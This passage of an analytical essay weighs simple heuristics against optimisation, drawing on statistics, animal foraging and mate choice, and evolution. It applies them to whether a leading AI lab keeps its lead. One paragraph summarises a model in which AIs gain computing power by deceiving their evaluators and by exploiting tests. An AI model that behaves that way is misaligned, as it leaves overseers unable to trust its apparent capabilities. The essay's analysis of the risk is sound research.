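A method that uses more information can predict less well because it may fit details of past data that do not recur, which statisticians call overfitting. Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2009), in *Fast and frugal forecasting*, illustrate this with New York's daily temperatures. They fitted curves of increasing complexity to the temperatures of 2004. A smooth curve with only a few bends missed the actual temperature by 2.8°C on average, and a jagged one with many more bends missed it by 2.4°C. But in predicting the temperatures of 2005, the smooth curve had the smallest error of all, and the more complex curves did progressively worse. The jagged curve had followed the cold snaps and warm spells of 2004, which did not come back on the same dates.

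One can split the average squared error of a prediction into three parts:

Error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between the truth and a method's average prediction across the different samples it could learn from. Variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to the next. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method can predict.

A baker opens a new shop and wants to predict its daily sales. Her other shops sell an average of 100 loaves a day. She doesn't know it, but the new one will average 110, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 30.

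She could predict 100 every day. This rule has a bias of 10 loaves, which adds 100 to the squared error, but it has no variance because it ignores the new shop's sales. Or she could use the new shop's own average so far, which has no bias but has a variance of 900 divided by the number of days. Noise adds another 900 to the squared error of both methods. After four days the average's variance is 225, so the simple rule predicts better. After nine days the two methods are equally good, and after 36 days the variance is 25, so the shop's own average is clearly better.

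In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love found a reversal of this kind in the house price data. Take-the-best predicted better than regression when both had learned from 20 comparisons between houses, but regression was better after 100.

Take-the-best seems to keep its variance low by ignoring how cues overlap. Ten cues form 45 pairs that might overlap, and 20 comparisons are too few to estimate all the overlaps well. Gigerenzer and Brighton checked this explanation with a version of take-the-best that takes the earlier cues into account when choosing each next one. On the city problem, this extra calculation reduced its accuracy to about the level of the machine-learning methods.

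### Dividing money equally

Investors face the same problem on a larger scale. In theory, an investor can calculate the best way to divide money among shares from each share's average return, how much that return varies, and how the returns move together. For 25 shares, this takes 350 estimates. A much simpler rule is to put the same amount into each.

In 2009, the economists DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal compared dividing money equally among investments with 14 models that calculate an optimal portfolio. According to Goldstein and Gigerenzer, none of the models did consistently better than equal division. They add that equal division is most likely to do well when returns are hard to predict, there is little past data and there are many investments to choose from.

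A rough calculation shows why past data are often insufficient for choosing between shares. If a share's monthly return has a standard deviation of 5%, ten years of data give its average return with a standard error of about 0.46 percentage points. If the true average returns of two shares differ by 0.2 points a month, an investor relying on those data will often put more money into the worse one. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 points would take 2,500 months of data, or more than 200 years.

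A faster computer cannot shorten those 200 years, so this is good evidence that computing power alone has limited value. It is weaker evidence about what a better investor could do, because an AI that reads every company's accounts and contracts can use more than past returns and may find differences between companies that the 14 models could not detect. Some of the models may also have done better than equal division in some markets.

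### Models between the extremes

Parpart and colleagues accept that simple rules can predict better than regression, but deny that ignoring information is the reason. A Bayesian model revises its prior beliefs as data arrive, and the stronger this prior is, the less the data change it. Parpart and colleagues prove that as the prior becomes infinitely strong, one such model turns into tallying and another into take-the-best. With no prior, both behave like regression. Heuristics and regression are therefore two ends of a scale, with many models in between.

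The baker can also choose something in between, by mixing her other shops' average with the new shop's own. If she gives the right weight to each, she does better than with either alone, however many days of data she has:

| Days of data | Always predict 100 | Use the shop's own average | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 900 | 90 |
| 4 | 100 | 225 | 69 |
| 9 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 36 | 100 | 25 | 20 |

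(The figures are squared errors without the noise.)

Parpart and colleagues tested their models on the same 20 data sets, randomly splitting each one a thousand times into comparisons for learning and for testing. A model with a medium-strength prior predicted best in all 20. They conclude that throwing information away is never best, because a model can give unreliable information a small weight instead.

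This is convincing in principle, but the baker has to know the right weights. After one day, the best mixture puts only 10% of the weight on the new shop's sales. If she puts 50% on them, her squared error is 250, much worse than if she had ignored them. Parpart and colleagues found the best strength for the prior by trying many strengths and comparing their results on the test cases. Someone who has to predict the future can't do that, and has to choose the strength beforehand, using the same scarce data or experience with other problems.

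The two sides are closer than they seem. Gigerenzer and Brighton also say that every method of prediction has to assume which patterns it will meet, and that heuristics succeed when their assumptions are right. Parpart and colleagues refute only the stronger claim that a mind with unlimited computing power would gain nothing from methods more complex than heuristics. Such a mind could gain something if it had a good idea of how far to trust its data.

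### When a simple rule fits

Gigerenzer and his colleagues use the term "ecological rationality" for the fit between a simple rule and its environment. According to Goldstein and Gigerenzer, take-the-best does relatively well when some cues are much more reliable than others, the cues overlap and data are scarce. Tallying does relatively well when the cues are about equally reliable.

The fit can be hard to judge in advance. Gigerenzer and Brighton constructed an artificial environment where the cues did not overlap and each mattered more than all the less important ones combined. This should have been ideal for take-the-best, which had no bias there, but a version that ordered the cues more carefully predicted better because it had less variance. The original take-the-best predicted better in a second environment, where every cue was perfectly reliable but some applied to more pairs than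 others.

A simple rule may also depend on work that other people have done. Before the 2003 Wimbledon men's tournament, Serwe and Frings asked German amateur tennis players which contestants they had heard of. Betting on the better-known player in each match would have been right 72% of the time, compared with 69% for the seeding by Wimbledon's experts. The difference is about four matches out of 127, so it may have been luck, and in 2005 other researchers found no advantage over the experts. Recognition probably did so well because newspapers write more about players who win, so journalists had already done much of the work for the amateurs. At the 2004 European football championship, however, laypeople's recognition predicted the results less well than the average expert did.

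Todd expects simple rules to cope well with change because the most important cues usually stay important. This is plausible for predicting city sizes, but a rival can change a cue on purpose. If a bank grants loans to any firm with rising sales, firms that need a loan will find ways to raise their sales for a few months. A lender that also checks debts, customers and bank statements is harder to fool, even if its model is slightly less accurate for honest firms.

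### What this means for a more capable AI

These results support a sceptical argument that does not depend on limited thinking time. A laboratory with a three-month lead may have to predict how its rivals will react to something nobody has done before. It has almost no past cases to learn from, and more computing power would not provide them. If a simple rule predicts best in such a situation, the rivals can use it too.

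But a leader with better AI can often get more data, or use experience from elsewhere. AI forecasters improved so much in 2026 partly because they could read far more than people can. Similarly, a baker with a thousand shops would know how much new shops usually differ from old ones, and so how much weight to give the first few days of sales.

An AI could also learn when to use a simple rule. *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference* (Binz, Gershman and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that works out its own strategies. If the agent knows which cues matter most, it learns to decide using a single cue. If it knows only which way each cue points, it learns to weigh them all equally, and if it knows neither, it learns to combine them with different weights. Since a system that looks for the best strategy can arrive at heuristics by itself, their success is no reason to think it would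 lose to someone who uses only heuristics.

How much an AI gains from having both methods depends on how well it chooses between them. Suppose that half of a company's decisions suit a simple rule, which gets 71% of them right, while a complex model gets 68%. For the other half, data are plentiful, and the model gets 85% right while the rule gets 75%. The company is right 73% of the time if it always uses the rule, 76.5% if it always uses the model, and 78% if it always picks the better method. To do better than always using the model, it has to pick the better method at least 77% of the time. An AI that has seen thousands of similar decisions may well manage this, but on the first decision of a new kind it could easily pick the wrong method.

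## Why animals use good-enough rules

Critics who doubt that recursive self-improvement leads to an overwhelming advantage point out that animals still use good-enough rules after billions of years of evolution. To them, this suggests that searching for the best option does not reliably win. How strong this evidence is depends on what the animals are actually doing and why natural selection has not given them anything better.

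### How rock ants choose a nest

Rock ants live in small colonies, and a few workers in each colony are always looking for a better home. *How ants use quorum sensing to estimate the average quality* describes how a colony moves:

1. A scout that finds a possible nest inspects it thoroughly, using many criteria.
2. If the nest seems promising, she leads other workers there one at a time, which is extremely slow.
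3. Ants that approve of the nest gather there. Once their number reaches a quorum, which an ant takes about two minutes to judge, they stop leading nestmates and start carrying them, which is much faster.

The quorum can change when the colony urgently needs a home.

An ant colony could choose a nest by a simple rule, in which each scout recruits others to any nest that meets her own standard and otherwise keeps searching. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* (Robinson, Franks and colleagues, 2011) showed with mathematical models and simulations that this rule could produce the same choices as an earlier theory, in which scouts compare nests directly and hesitate longer before recruiting to a poor one. Single ants can compare nests, according to *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options*, but they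 don't need to for the colony to choose well.

An ant colony could choose the better of two nests without any ant comparing them if its ants have different standards. Masuda, O'shea-Wheller and colleagues (2015) modelled this possibility in *Computational model of collective nest selection by ants with heterogeneous acceptance thresholds*. Suppose the ants' standards are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the two nests have qualities of 0.5 and 0.8. Half the ants that visit the first nest accept it, and 80% of those that visit the second accept that one. If every ant that has accepted a nest brings one visitor to it per round, a single ant at each nest becomes about 8 ants at the first and 19 at the second after five rounds. With a quorum of 15 ants, the colony moves to the second nest.

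Each ant settles for a good-enough nest, but the colony comes close to choosing the best nest its scouts have found. Simple rules in a system's parts are therefore poor evidence that the system's decisions are only good enough.

### How females choose a mate

A female looking for a mate faces a problem like Ana's with the flats. She could visit a set number of males and return to the best (biologists call this best-of-n), or accept the first male above a threshold. *Males of a sexually cannibalistic spider chemically assess relative female quality* notes that best-of-n requires a good memory if she meets the males one after another. The threshold rule requires no memory, so it is more likely to evolve in animals with small brains.

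Females generally don't search for long. In a survey reported in *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating*, females visited fewer than five males on average, and the highest number on record was 24, for fiddler crabs. If male quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of three males averages 0.75 and the best of 24 averages 0.96, so a female who visits eight times as many males gets a mate only 28% better on average.

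She can also get an average of 0.75 by accepting the first male above 0.5, which takes two visits on average instead of three. In 1990 the ecologist Leslie Real showed that when searching is costly, a well-chosen threshold does better than best-of-n. But to choose a good threshold, the female has to know roughly how good the available males are. If none exceeds 0.4 this year, a female who insists on 0.5 doesn't mate, while one who takes the best of three still does reasonably well.

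It can be hard to tell which rule an animal follows. The simulations in *Mate choice strategies in a spatially-explicit model environment* gave identical results for some thresholds and some values of n. In *Comparative evaluation over time during mate choice in the green swordtail*, female fish seemed to compare each male with the previous one, but no single model explained their choices. Some females, like the poison frogs in *Only distance matters*, hardly choose at all. More searching doesn't guarantee a better mate. In *Females sample more males at high nesting densities*, females visited an average of 3.8 males where nests were crowded and 2.5 where they were not, but the females in crowded areas ended up with less attractive mates.

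### When to leave a patch of food

A bird eating berries from a bush finds fewer and fewer as it goes on. According to the marginal value theorem, which the biologist Eric Charnov published in 1976, the bird gets the most food if it leaves once its rate of finding berries falls to the average for its whole habitat, including travel time between bushes. To follow this exactly, the bird would have to know that average. A simpler rule would be to leave after several minutes without finding a berry.

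The bird may get almost as much food with the simpler rule. Suppose it needs ten minutes to fly to another bush, and in every ten minutes at a bush it finds 63% of the berries that are left. Its intake is highest if it leaves after about eleven and a half minutes, but it still gets 95% of that intake if it stays for 17 minutes and 93% if it leaves after seven.

### Satisficing or optimal foraging

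In 1992 the ecologist David Ward proposed satisficing as an alternative to optimal foraging theory, which explains animals' feeding behaviour by working out what would maximise some benefit, such as energy gained per hour. He drew partly on an experiment in which Peter Nonacs and Lawrence Dill fed ant colonies sugary liquids of different strengths. Colonies on the full-strength food did not grow significantly faster than those on food half as strong. Ward argued that ants could therefore satisfice by treating the two foods alike.

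Nonacs and Dill (1993) replied in *Is Satisficing an Alternative to Optimal Foraging Theory?* that the ants had not treated the foods alike, since colonies offered a choice consistently preferred the stronger one. They had also made the patch with better food more dangerous. The difference in calories between the patches did not predict which one the ants used, but the difference in how much the colony would grow explained about 82% of the variation. The colonies used both patches equally when the extra growth from the better food roughly made up for the ants that died getting it.

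Nonacs and Dill also thought Ward's idea could not be tested. If satisficing means getting enough to survive and reproduce, every living species does it. If it means behaving less than optimally, a few imperfect animals are enough to confirm it. For example, Ward cited a study of ground squirrels in which only 63% chose the best diet. Nonacs and Dill asked whether he would still call it satisficing if the figure rose to 99%.

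They also answered the argument from limited time. If an animal has to decide within a second, a quick and fairly accurate rule *is* the optimal one. If its rule is poor, animals with a better rule should spread and replace it.

The ant experiment is good evidence for their side, because the colonies balanced food against danger much more finely than survival required. But their general position is harder to refute than they admit. They say that researchers can test many models, each with a different assumption about what the animal maximises. A researcher who tries energy, then safety, then growth will probably find something that fits, much as one can choose Ana's search costs to match her behaviour. Nonacs and Dill had a reason to expect growth to fit, since it is closer to the number of offspring than energy is. Still, *The eureka fallacy of optimization* reasonably argues that, in general,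 researchers should show that optimisation is happening before they use it as an explanation.

### Foraging that guards against mistakes

In *Info-Gap Robust-Satisficing Model of Foraging Behavior*, Carmel and Ben-Haim (2005) tried to make satisficing testable. In their model, an animal needs a minimum amount of energy and doesn't know how wrong its estimates are. It chooses the option that allows the largest error in those estimates while still providing the minimum.

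Suppose a bird gains 10 joules a minute where it is and expects to gain 12 in the next patch. It has 100 minutes left to feed, and moving uses 100 joules. Its expected net gain is 1,000 joules if it stays and 1,100 if it moves, so moving is better on average. But if it needs 400 joules, staying is slightly safer. It would still get enough if the rate where it is turned out to be 60% lower than expected. If it moves, the rate can be only 58% lower, because it also has to replace the energy it used to move. If it needs 600 joules, moving is safer, because the rate can be 42% lower than expected, compared with 40% if it stays.

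The model therefore predicts that animals under little pressure will stay in a patch longer than the optimal time given by Charnov's theorem. Carmel and Ben-Haim found 26 studies that compared real animals with the theorem. In 19 of them the animals stayed longer than the theorem predicts, in four they left at about the predicted time, and in three the results fitted neither theory. Bluegill sunfish, for instance, stayed between 4% and 157% longer than the theorem predicts, while 11 of 12 starlings in another study left at the predicted time.

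This shows that the simplest version of optimal foraging is often wrong, but not that Carmel and Ben-Haim are right. Animals might also stay too long because travelling is dangerous or because they are slow to notice that the food is running out. The prediction depends on how much food the animals needed, which Carmel and Ben-Haim could not measure. They inferred that the need was low because many of the animals had plenty to eat and none died. A better test would be to make the same animals hungrier and see whether they left sooner.

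Carmel and Ben-Haim also concede that their forager optimises the trade-off between how much food it gets and how reliably it gets enough. The dispute is then more about what animals optimise, and with what information, than about whether they optimise.

### What the dispute means for the argument from evolution

Either answer weakens the argument of critics who use animals as evidence against an overwhelming advantage. If Nonacs and Dill are right, animals use simple rules because those rules are best under an animal's constraints, which an AI may not share. If Ward is right, natural selection often produces behavior that is only good enough, so it may never have produced animals that search for the best option. Their absence would then be weak evidence that such a search would lose.

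The critics' argument works only if natural selection was powerful enough to have found any better way of making decisions, and if the reasons it produced simple rules also apply to machines.

In *Gigerenzer's Evolutionary Arguments against Rational Choice Theory* (2011), the philosopher Armin Schulz questions the argument by Gigerenzer and his colleagues that natural selection would have given people simple heuristics instead of the ability to weigh every option by its expected utility. Schulz argues that we know too little about our evolutionary past to tell whether the premises are true. For example, quick rules would have been more valuable if our ancestors usually had seconds to decide than if they usually had hours. Living animals provide better evidence because biologists can measure how long an ant takes to decide and what it gains.

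Whether the evidence carries over to machines depends on why natural selection stops short of producing the best possible decision-maker. There are several reasons, and some apply to AI much more than others.

### The price of a better brain

A better brain takes energy and materials that an animal could use for something else. In an experiment reported in 2013, Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for larger or smaller brains. After two generations, the brains of the two groups differed by about 9%. Large-brained females did better in a number-learning test, but the large-brained fish had smaller guts and about 19% fewer young in their first brood. To make up for having fewer young, about 23% more of them would have to survive to breed. When the researchers later put the fish in streams with a predator, large-brained females survived about 13.5% better than small-brained ones,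 but large-brained males survived no better than small-brained males.

Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki (2003) found a similar trade-off in fruit flies. They bred flies that were better at learning to avoid bitter food. When food was scarce, the larvae of these flies competed for it less well than other larvae, even though the contest required no learning. Eliassen, Jørgensen and colleagues (2009) wrote in *Quantifying the Adaptive Value of Learning in Foraging Behavior* that the value of information depends on how useful it is and on what an animal gives up to collect it.

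This reason partly applies to AI, because a laboratory that uses chips and electricity to think longer about one decision cannot use them for something else. But each guppy has to grow and feed its own brain, and it uses that same brain for easy and hard decisions. A company can train a model once and spread the cost across all its copies. If training costs a billion dollars and the copies make a billion decisions, that is a dollar per decision. The company can also use a small model for easy decisions and a large one for hard decisions.

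### Improvements too small to spread

Luck affects which animals breed, so an improvement can disappear by chance. The smaller its benefit, the more luck matters. This stops selection from improving a trait beyond a certain level, which the geneticist Michael Lynch calls the drift barrier.

Suppose a mutation gives an animal 0.001% more offspring. In a breeding population of 10,000, it is only about 1.2 times as likely to spread to every member as a mutation with no effect, and about 1.5 times as likely as one that reduces offspring by the same amount. Random changes to a trait that already works well usually make it worse. If harmful mutations of this size are twice as common as helpful ones, more of them will spread, and the trait will deteriorate until the effects of mutations are large enough for selection to outweigh chance. In a population of a million, the same helpful mutation is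 40 times as likely to spread as one with no effect, so selection can bring the trait closer to perfection.

Laboratories also face a drift barrier, because test results depend partly on luck. Suppose an AI succeeds at about half its tasks, and a laboratory runs 10,000 tests on the old version and 10,000 on the new one. The laboratory cannot reliably tell an improvement of less than about 1.4 percentage points from chance. It needs about two million tests of each version to detect an improvement of 0.1 points. That may be practical if a computer can check the answers in seconds, but not if each test is a six-month research project. However, engineers can often avoid the problem by reasoning. If a change makes a program give exactly the same answers with 1% less computation, they don't need statistics to know that it helps.

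Random changes can also favour designs that are hard to break over designs that perform best. Harris (2026) explains this in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* with a landscape in which height stands for fitness, the rate at which an organism reproduces. Mutation soon moves offspring off a narrow peak but leaves most of those on a broad hill at high fitness. For example, a landscape with two traits might have one peak with a fitness of 2 that is about as wide as a typical mutation, and another with a fitness of 1 that is ten times as wide. By Harris's formula, the population on the lower peak grows faster in the long run (0.90 versus 0.76 per generation). Biologists call this the survival of the flattest, and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

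Software copies are normally exact, so a company can keep its best system even if any small change would ruin it. Training a successor can alter abilities and goals in ways nobody intended, but the company can test the new version and keep the old one if the new one is worse.

### Building on what exists

Natural selection cannot plan, so each change has to be useful, or at least not too harmful, when it appears. For example, a nerve that controls the voice box runs from the brain down into the chest, loops around a large artery near the heart and comes back up the neck. This route was direct in our fish ancestors, but evolution never rerouted the nerve, and in a giraffe the detour is several metres long.

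In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Yudkowsky calculates how much this slows the evolution of anything with several parts. Suppose mutation B raises fitness by 5%, but only in animals that already have mutation A. When 1% of the population has A, B raises fitness by only 0.05% on average, so its chance of spreading is about one in a thousand. B usually has to wait until A is common, which can take hundreds of generations. A programmer, by contrast, can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon and post it online for others to copy.

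Evolution may never find a better way of deciding if every small step towards it makes an animal worse off, though an engineer might. This limit largely does not apply to self-improving machines. An AI that understands its own design could change many parts at once, accept a temporary loss for a later gain, or copy an idea from a completely different system.

But engineers don't always understand what they are changing. Nobody can read the billions of numbers in a large AI model and work out which to alter, so laboratories train models through many small adjustments that reduce errors on examples. They then try variations and keep what works. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggests that blind trial and error may find improvements that analysis misses in systems too complex for people to understand. It can also be fast, since a thousand one-minute tests take less than 17 hours.

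Companies also build on what they have. A laboratory with thousands of programs written for one kind of chip may keep using it even when another would be better. But the laboratory can decide to pay to switch, whereas natural selection could not rearrange the giraffe's laryngeal nerve if the generations in between would have been unable to breathe.

### Targets that move

Selection also fails to produce the best design because the best design changes before a population reaches it. In 1977, the biologists Peter and Rosemary Grant saw a drought kill most of the medium ground finches on the Galápagos island of Daphne Major. Those with large beaks survived more often because they could crack the hard seeds that remained. After heavy rain in 1983, small seeds became plentiful and finches with smaller beaks did better. If conditions reverse every few years, there is too little time for selection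 to perfect a beak for either kind of seed.

A flexible rule might cope with such changes, but it needs more brain tissue, and its advantage depends on how often conditions change. If a female's threshold for accepting a mate works well in nine years out of ten, being able to adjust it may not be worth the extra tissue.

AI has an advantage in a changing environment because it can learn about a new situation in hours, without waiting for its descendants to adapt. This helps with changes in the weather or the price of copper, but it helps less when the change comes from competitors who also use AI. A plan for defending a network may be excellent against this month's attackers but poor against next month's, and faster AI makes the attackers change faster too. A changing environment is therefore one of the better reasons to expect that AI systems will also have to settle for decisions that are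 good enough for now.

Time pressure also limits self-improvement directly. A laboratory that spends a year perfecting its AI for a market that changes in the meantime may do worse than one that spends three months on a rougher version.

### Bacteria that kept improving

Despite all these limits, evolution does not seem to reach a standstill soon. The best evidence comes from an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988. He founded twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor and kept them in flasks, with a small amount of fresh sugar every day. His team has regularly frozen samples, so it can thaw the ancestor and make it compete with its descendants.

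In *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations* (2013), Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski analysed 50,000 generations. By the end, the bacteria were growing about 70% faster than their ancestor when the two competed. The researchers compared a curve that levels off at a maximum with a power law, which keeps rising ever more slowly, and the power law fitted better. When they fitted both to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law also predicted the later results more accurately, while the levelling curve predicted too little improvement.

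Even in a very simple and constant environment, the bacteria had not found the best way to live after 50,000 generations. This counts against the claim that evolution has had time to find the best rules. Nobody can rule out a distant maximum, since curves with and without a maximum look alike until growth gets close to it.

On the fitted curve, fitness rises by roughly 45% in the first 10,000 generations but by only three or four percentage points in the fifth 10,000. Fitness grows roughly with the tenth root of time, so each doubling takes about a thousand times as long as the one before. In the growth equation for self-improvement, this is a returns exponent r of about −9, far below the 1 that exponential growth needs. Improvement can therefore have no ceiling and still be much too slow to give anyone an overwhelming advantage.

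But the bacteria had hardly any way to use their gains to find further gains. A cell that digests sugar faster isn't better at producing useful mutations. Some populations evolved much higher mutation rates and improved somewhat faster than the others, although most of their extra mutations were useless or harmful. An AI that is good at research could produce both more changes and a higher proportion of useful ones. The experiment shows how quickly returns can shrink when changes remain random, but we can't infer the value of r for AI from it.

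One population also made a sudden leap. The flasks had always contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot eat when oxygen is present. After more than 30,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to eat it and grew several times as large. Lenski's team restarted the experiment from frozen samples and found that the ability depended on earlier mutations. The other eleven populations left the citrate unused, although a chemist could have identified it as food from the list of ingredients at the start.

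### Descendants by design

Harris's model is meant to describe how evolution would work if AI systems designed their own descendants. It uses a branching tree of programs rather than a population that wanders back and forth through random mutations. Each program proposes successors, which may have little in common with it. A program's fitness in the model is the amount of computing power people give its descendants.

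Harris shows that fitness need not rise automatically, because the mathematics allows for AIs that are bad designers. If every program proposes only successors slightly worse than itself, fitness falls with each generation.

In the long run, a program's success depends on its whole line of descendants. Suppose the programs in line A always have a fitness of 1.2, while those in line B have a fitness of 0.8 for three generations and 1.5 after that. After three generations, A is more than three times as large as B, but from the ninth generation on, B is larger. A laboratory that looks only at current results would probably have shut B down before then, which would be as short-sighted as natural selection. An AI or a person who foresaw B's growth would keep it going, but the advantage of foresight depends on whether those who control the computing power act on it.

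Harris then proves that fitness does approach the highest value the programs can reach if that value is finite and every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy only makes further copies of itself. Suppose 10% of the successors of a program with a fitness of 2 are locked copies, and the other successors and all their descendants have a fitness of 0.5. After four more generations, the locked copies and their descendants make up about 97% of the population. A company can do something similar by keeping old versions of its AI and going back to them if the new ones disappoint.

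Animals, unlike these programs, cannot keep a successful ancestor in storage. But the theorem doesn't establish how high the highest reachable value is or how long the programs take to approach it. If the first program can only propose small variations on itself, the best program it can reach may be barely better than the first. If fitness has no upper limit, the result no longer holds, and large numbers of very poor programs can keep appearing alongside the excellent ones. Harris also acknowledges that the model leaves out a great deal. His programs don't communicate, form alliances or respond to one another, and they cannot combine ideas from different lines, which real laboratories do routinely.

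Harris's last result covers AIs that can gain computing power either by being useful or by deceiving the people who judge them. If the effects of usefulness and deception add up, the two traits evolve independently, and the theorem's conditions hold, the population ends up as useful and as deceptive as it can get. Harris suggests allocating computing power based on objective tests instead of human judgement, though he notes that an AI could still learn to exploit the tests.

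Animals are tested more harshly, because a guppy cannot escape a predator by seeming to swim faster than it does. An AI that has only had to impress its evaluators may be much less capable than it seemed when it competes with a rival.

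## Whether the leader stays ahead

Even if a laboratory's AI is as good as its test scores suggest and improves faster each year, the laboratory may not widen its lead, because its rivals are improving too. The outcome depends heavily on how many months behind they are.

### What a four-month lag is worth

Suppose two laboratories follow the same path, one of them L months behind the other, and capability doubles every D months. The leader has then had L/D more doublings, so it is ahead by a factor of:

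2^(L/D)

| Lag | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 1.1 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 4 months | 1.3 | 2 | 16 |
| 12 months | 2 | 8 | 4,096 |

A four-month lead makes the leader twice as capable as its rival if capability doubles every four months, and sixteen times as capable if it doubles every month. If capability affected win rates the way computing power did in Jones's Hex experiments, the leader would win about 70% of games in the first case and 97% in the second.

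The lag may not stay at four months when progress speeds up, however. It shrinks if both laboratories speed up on the same day.

Now suppose instead that both laboratories have been doubling every four months, and that a laboratory starts doubling every month only when its own AI reaches a certain level. The leader has just reached that level, and the follower needs four months to get there. In that time the leader doubles four times and the follower once, so the gap grows from twofold to sixteenfold and then stays there.

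The leader can influence which of these happens by deciding whether to sell its best model. If it does, rivals can start using the model for their own research the same day instead of having to build one themselves.

### How long leaders have led

The research organisation Epoch AI has worked out which released model had the highest score on its Epoch Capabilities Index at each point since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. From then until June 2026, 17 models took the lead and kept it for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

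A company can lead for longer than any of its models, because it often replaces its own model at the top. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 overtook it, and OpenAI stayed ahead for 194 days in a row. In 2025, OpenAI's o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro led one after another.

Epoch AI also counts any higher score as a change of leader, however small the difference. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, just below the leading score of 161.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Each score could easily be off by several points, so the index shows that the two models were close but not which was better.

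Open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to run, are a useful test of how fast followers catch up. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. A similar analysis in October 2025 found a three-month lag.

The lag may be longer than four months. The average gap was eight points on the index. Edwards and Emberson compare this to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The lag also looks longer in the June 2026 scores. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored slightly below Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released about seven months earlier.

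Open models that can run on a home computer trail the best AI by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's review of its 2025 work. Epoch AI concludes that a company would find it hard to keep a market advantage unless it keeps improving its models or offers better services around them.

This record counts against a lasting lead under recent conditions, but it comes from a period in which people did most of the research.

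### Models that nobody outside has seen

Public comparisons can miss a lead because laboratories also have unreleased models, like the ones METR examined at Anthropic. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, says that AI companies run their AI with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as members of the public do. A rival that bought the same model might therefore get much less research out of it.

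Release dates can make the wrong laboratory look like the leader. Suppose laboratory A finishes a model in January and releases it in June, while laboratory B finishes an equally good one in April and releases it in May. To the public, B appears to lead by a month, although A had the same capability three months earlier.

But METR's assessment covered only Anthropic. Anthropic's competitors may have unreleased models that are just as good, so we can't conclude that it has a large hidden lead. The comparison with open models is easier to interpret. If closed laboratories typically hold back finished models for longer than open developers do, open models lag by more than the gap between public release dates.

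### Why a lead might last

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that slow growth in AI could still give someone a decisive advantage. His argument relied on the idea that the value of a lead depends on how much progress happens during it. An air force from 1945 would have beaten one from 1915 in almost any battle. If AI made technology advance ten times as fast, a three-year lead would amount to as much progress as those 30 years.

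Kokotajlo's comparison is a good reason not to dismiss leads of a few months or years, but the leader also has to build the aircraft it designs. If AI speeds up invention tenfold and factories still take three years to build, the leader may have designs from 1945 while still flying aeroplanes from 1918. The comparison also assumes that the other side doesn't copy the designs in the meantime.

Secrecy makes copying harder, and Anthropic redacted METR's report partly to avoid helping its competitors. But if a description alone could help them, a single leak could end the advantage. ETV Bharat quotes Sam McCandlish as calling the information commercially sensitive, which would be a reason for secrecy even if the methods were ordinary.

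A leader may also be able to use its revenue to extend its lead. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computing power, which helps to build better AI. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the part of 2026 before he wrote, it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year.

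His figures for individual companies show that this cycle can also help a challenger. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year, and Anthropic's tenfold. If a company starts with a fifth of its rival's revenue and grows tenfold a year while the rival grows 3.5-fold, it catches up in about 18 months. Todd also expects fierce competition from open-source models to keep prices below what AI is worth to its users. A leader with close competitors therefore earns less from its lead than one that is far ahead.

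### Why rivals catch up

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) lists how one laboratory's improvements reach others. Laboratories watch their competitors, exchange scientific information and reuse the same software. They hire from the same pool, depend on the same infrastructure and can sometimes use the same models. An engineer who changes jobs may know which ideas failed at her old laboratory, which alone can save the new one months of work. A supplier that develops a better chip will usually want to sell it to all the laboratories.

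Copying can limit a lead even if the leader is always the better researcher. Suppose the leader doubles its capability every month, while the follower's own research would double its capability every four months. Without copying, the gap would widen forever. If the follower also copies enough each month to close a quarter of the gap, measured in doublings, the gap settles at three doublings. At that point the follower gains a quarter of a doubling a month from its own research and three-quarters from copying, which matches the leader's pace.

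The leader in this example stays eight times as capable as the follower. If the follower closes only a twentieth of the gap each month, the gap settles at 15 doublings, and the leader is almost 33,000 times as capable. A laboratory can therefore leak constantly and still keep an enormous lead, if it leaks slowly enough relative to how fast it improves.

### Trading or working alone

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about how much a project loses by working in isolation. Ben Hoffman argues in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* that self-improvement leads to a single dominant AI only if it is the fastest way to improve an AI. Even a project that improves itself quickly might fall behind a rival that trades with the rest of the economy.

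For example, suppose an AI that works only on itself doubles its capability every eight months, while one that sells its services and buys other people's improvements doubles its capability every five. After 40 months, the first is 32 times as capable as it was and the second is 256 times as capable, so the first has fallen far behind despite its large improvement.

Hoffman considers a project that can buy hardware but has to develop its own algorithms. Its intelligence depends on the following quantity, where S is the quality of its software and H is the amount of its hardware:

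S^α × H^β

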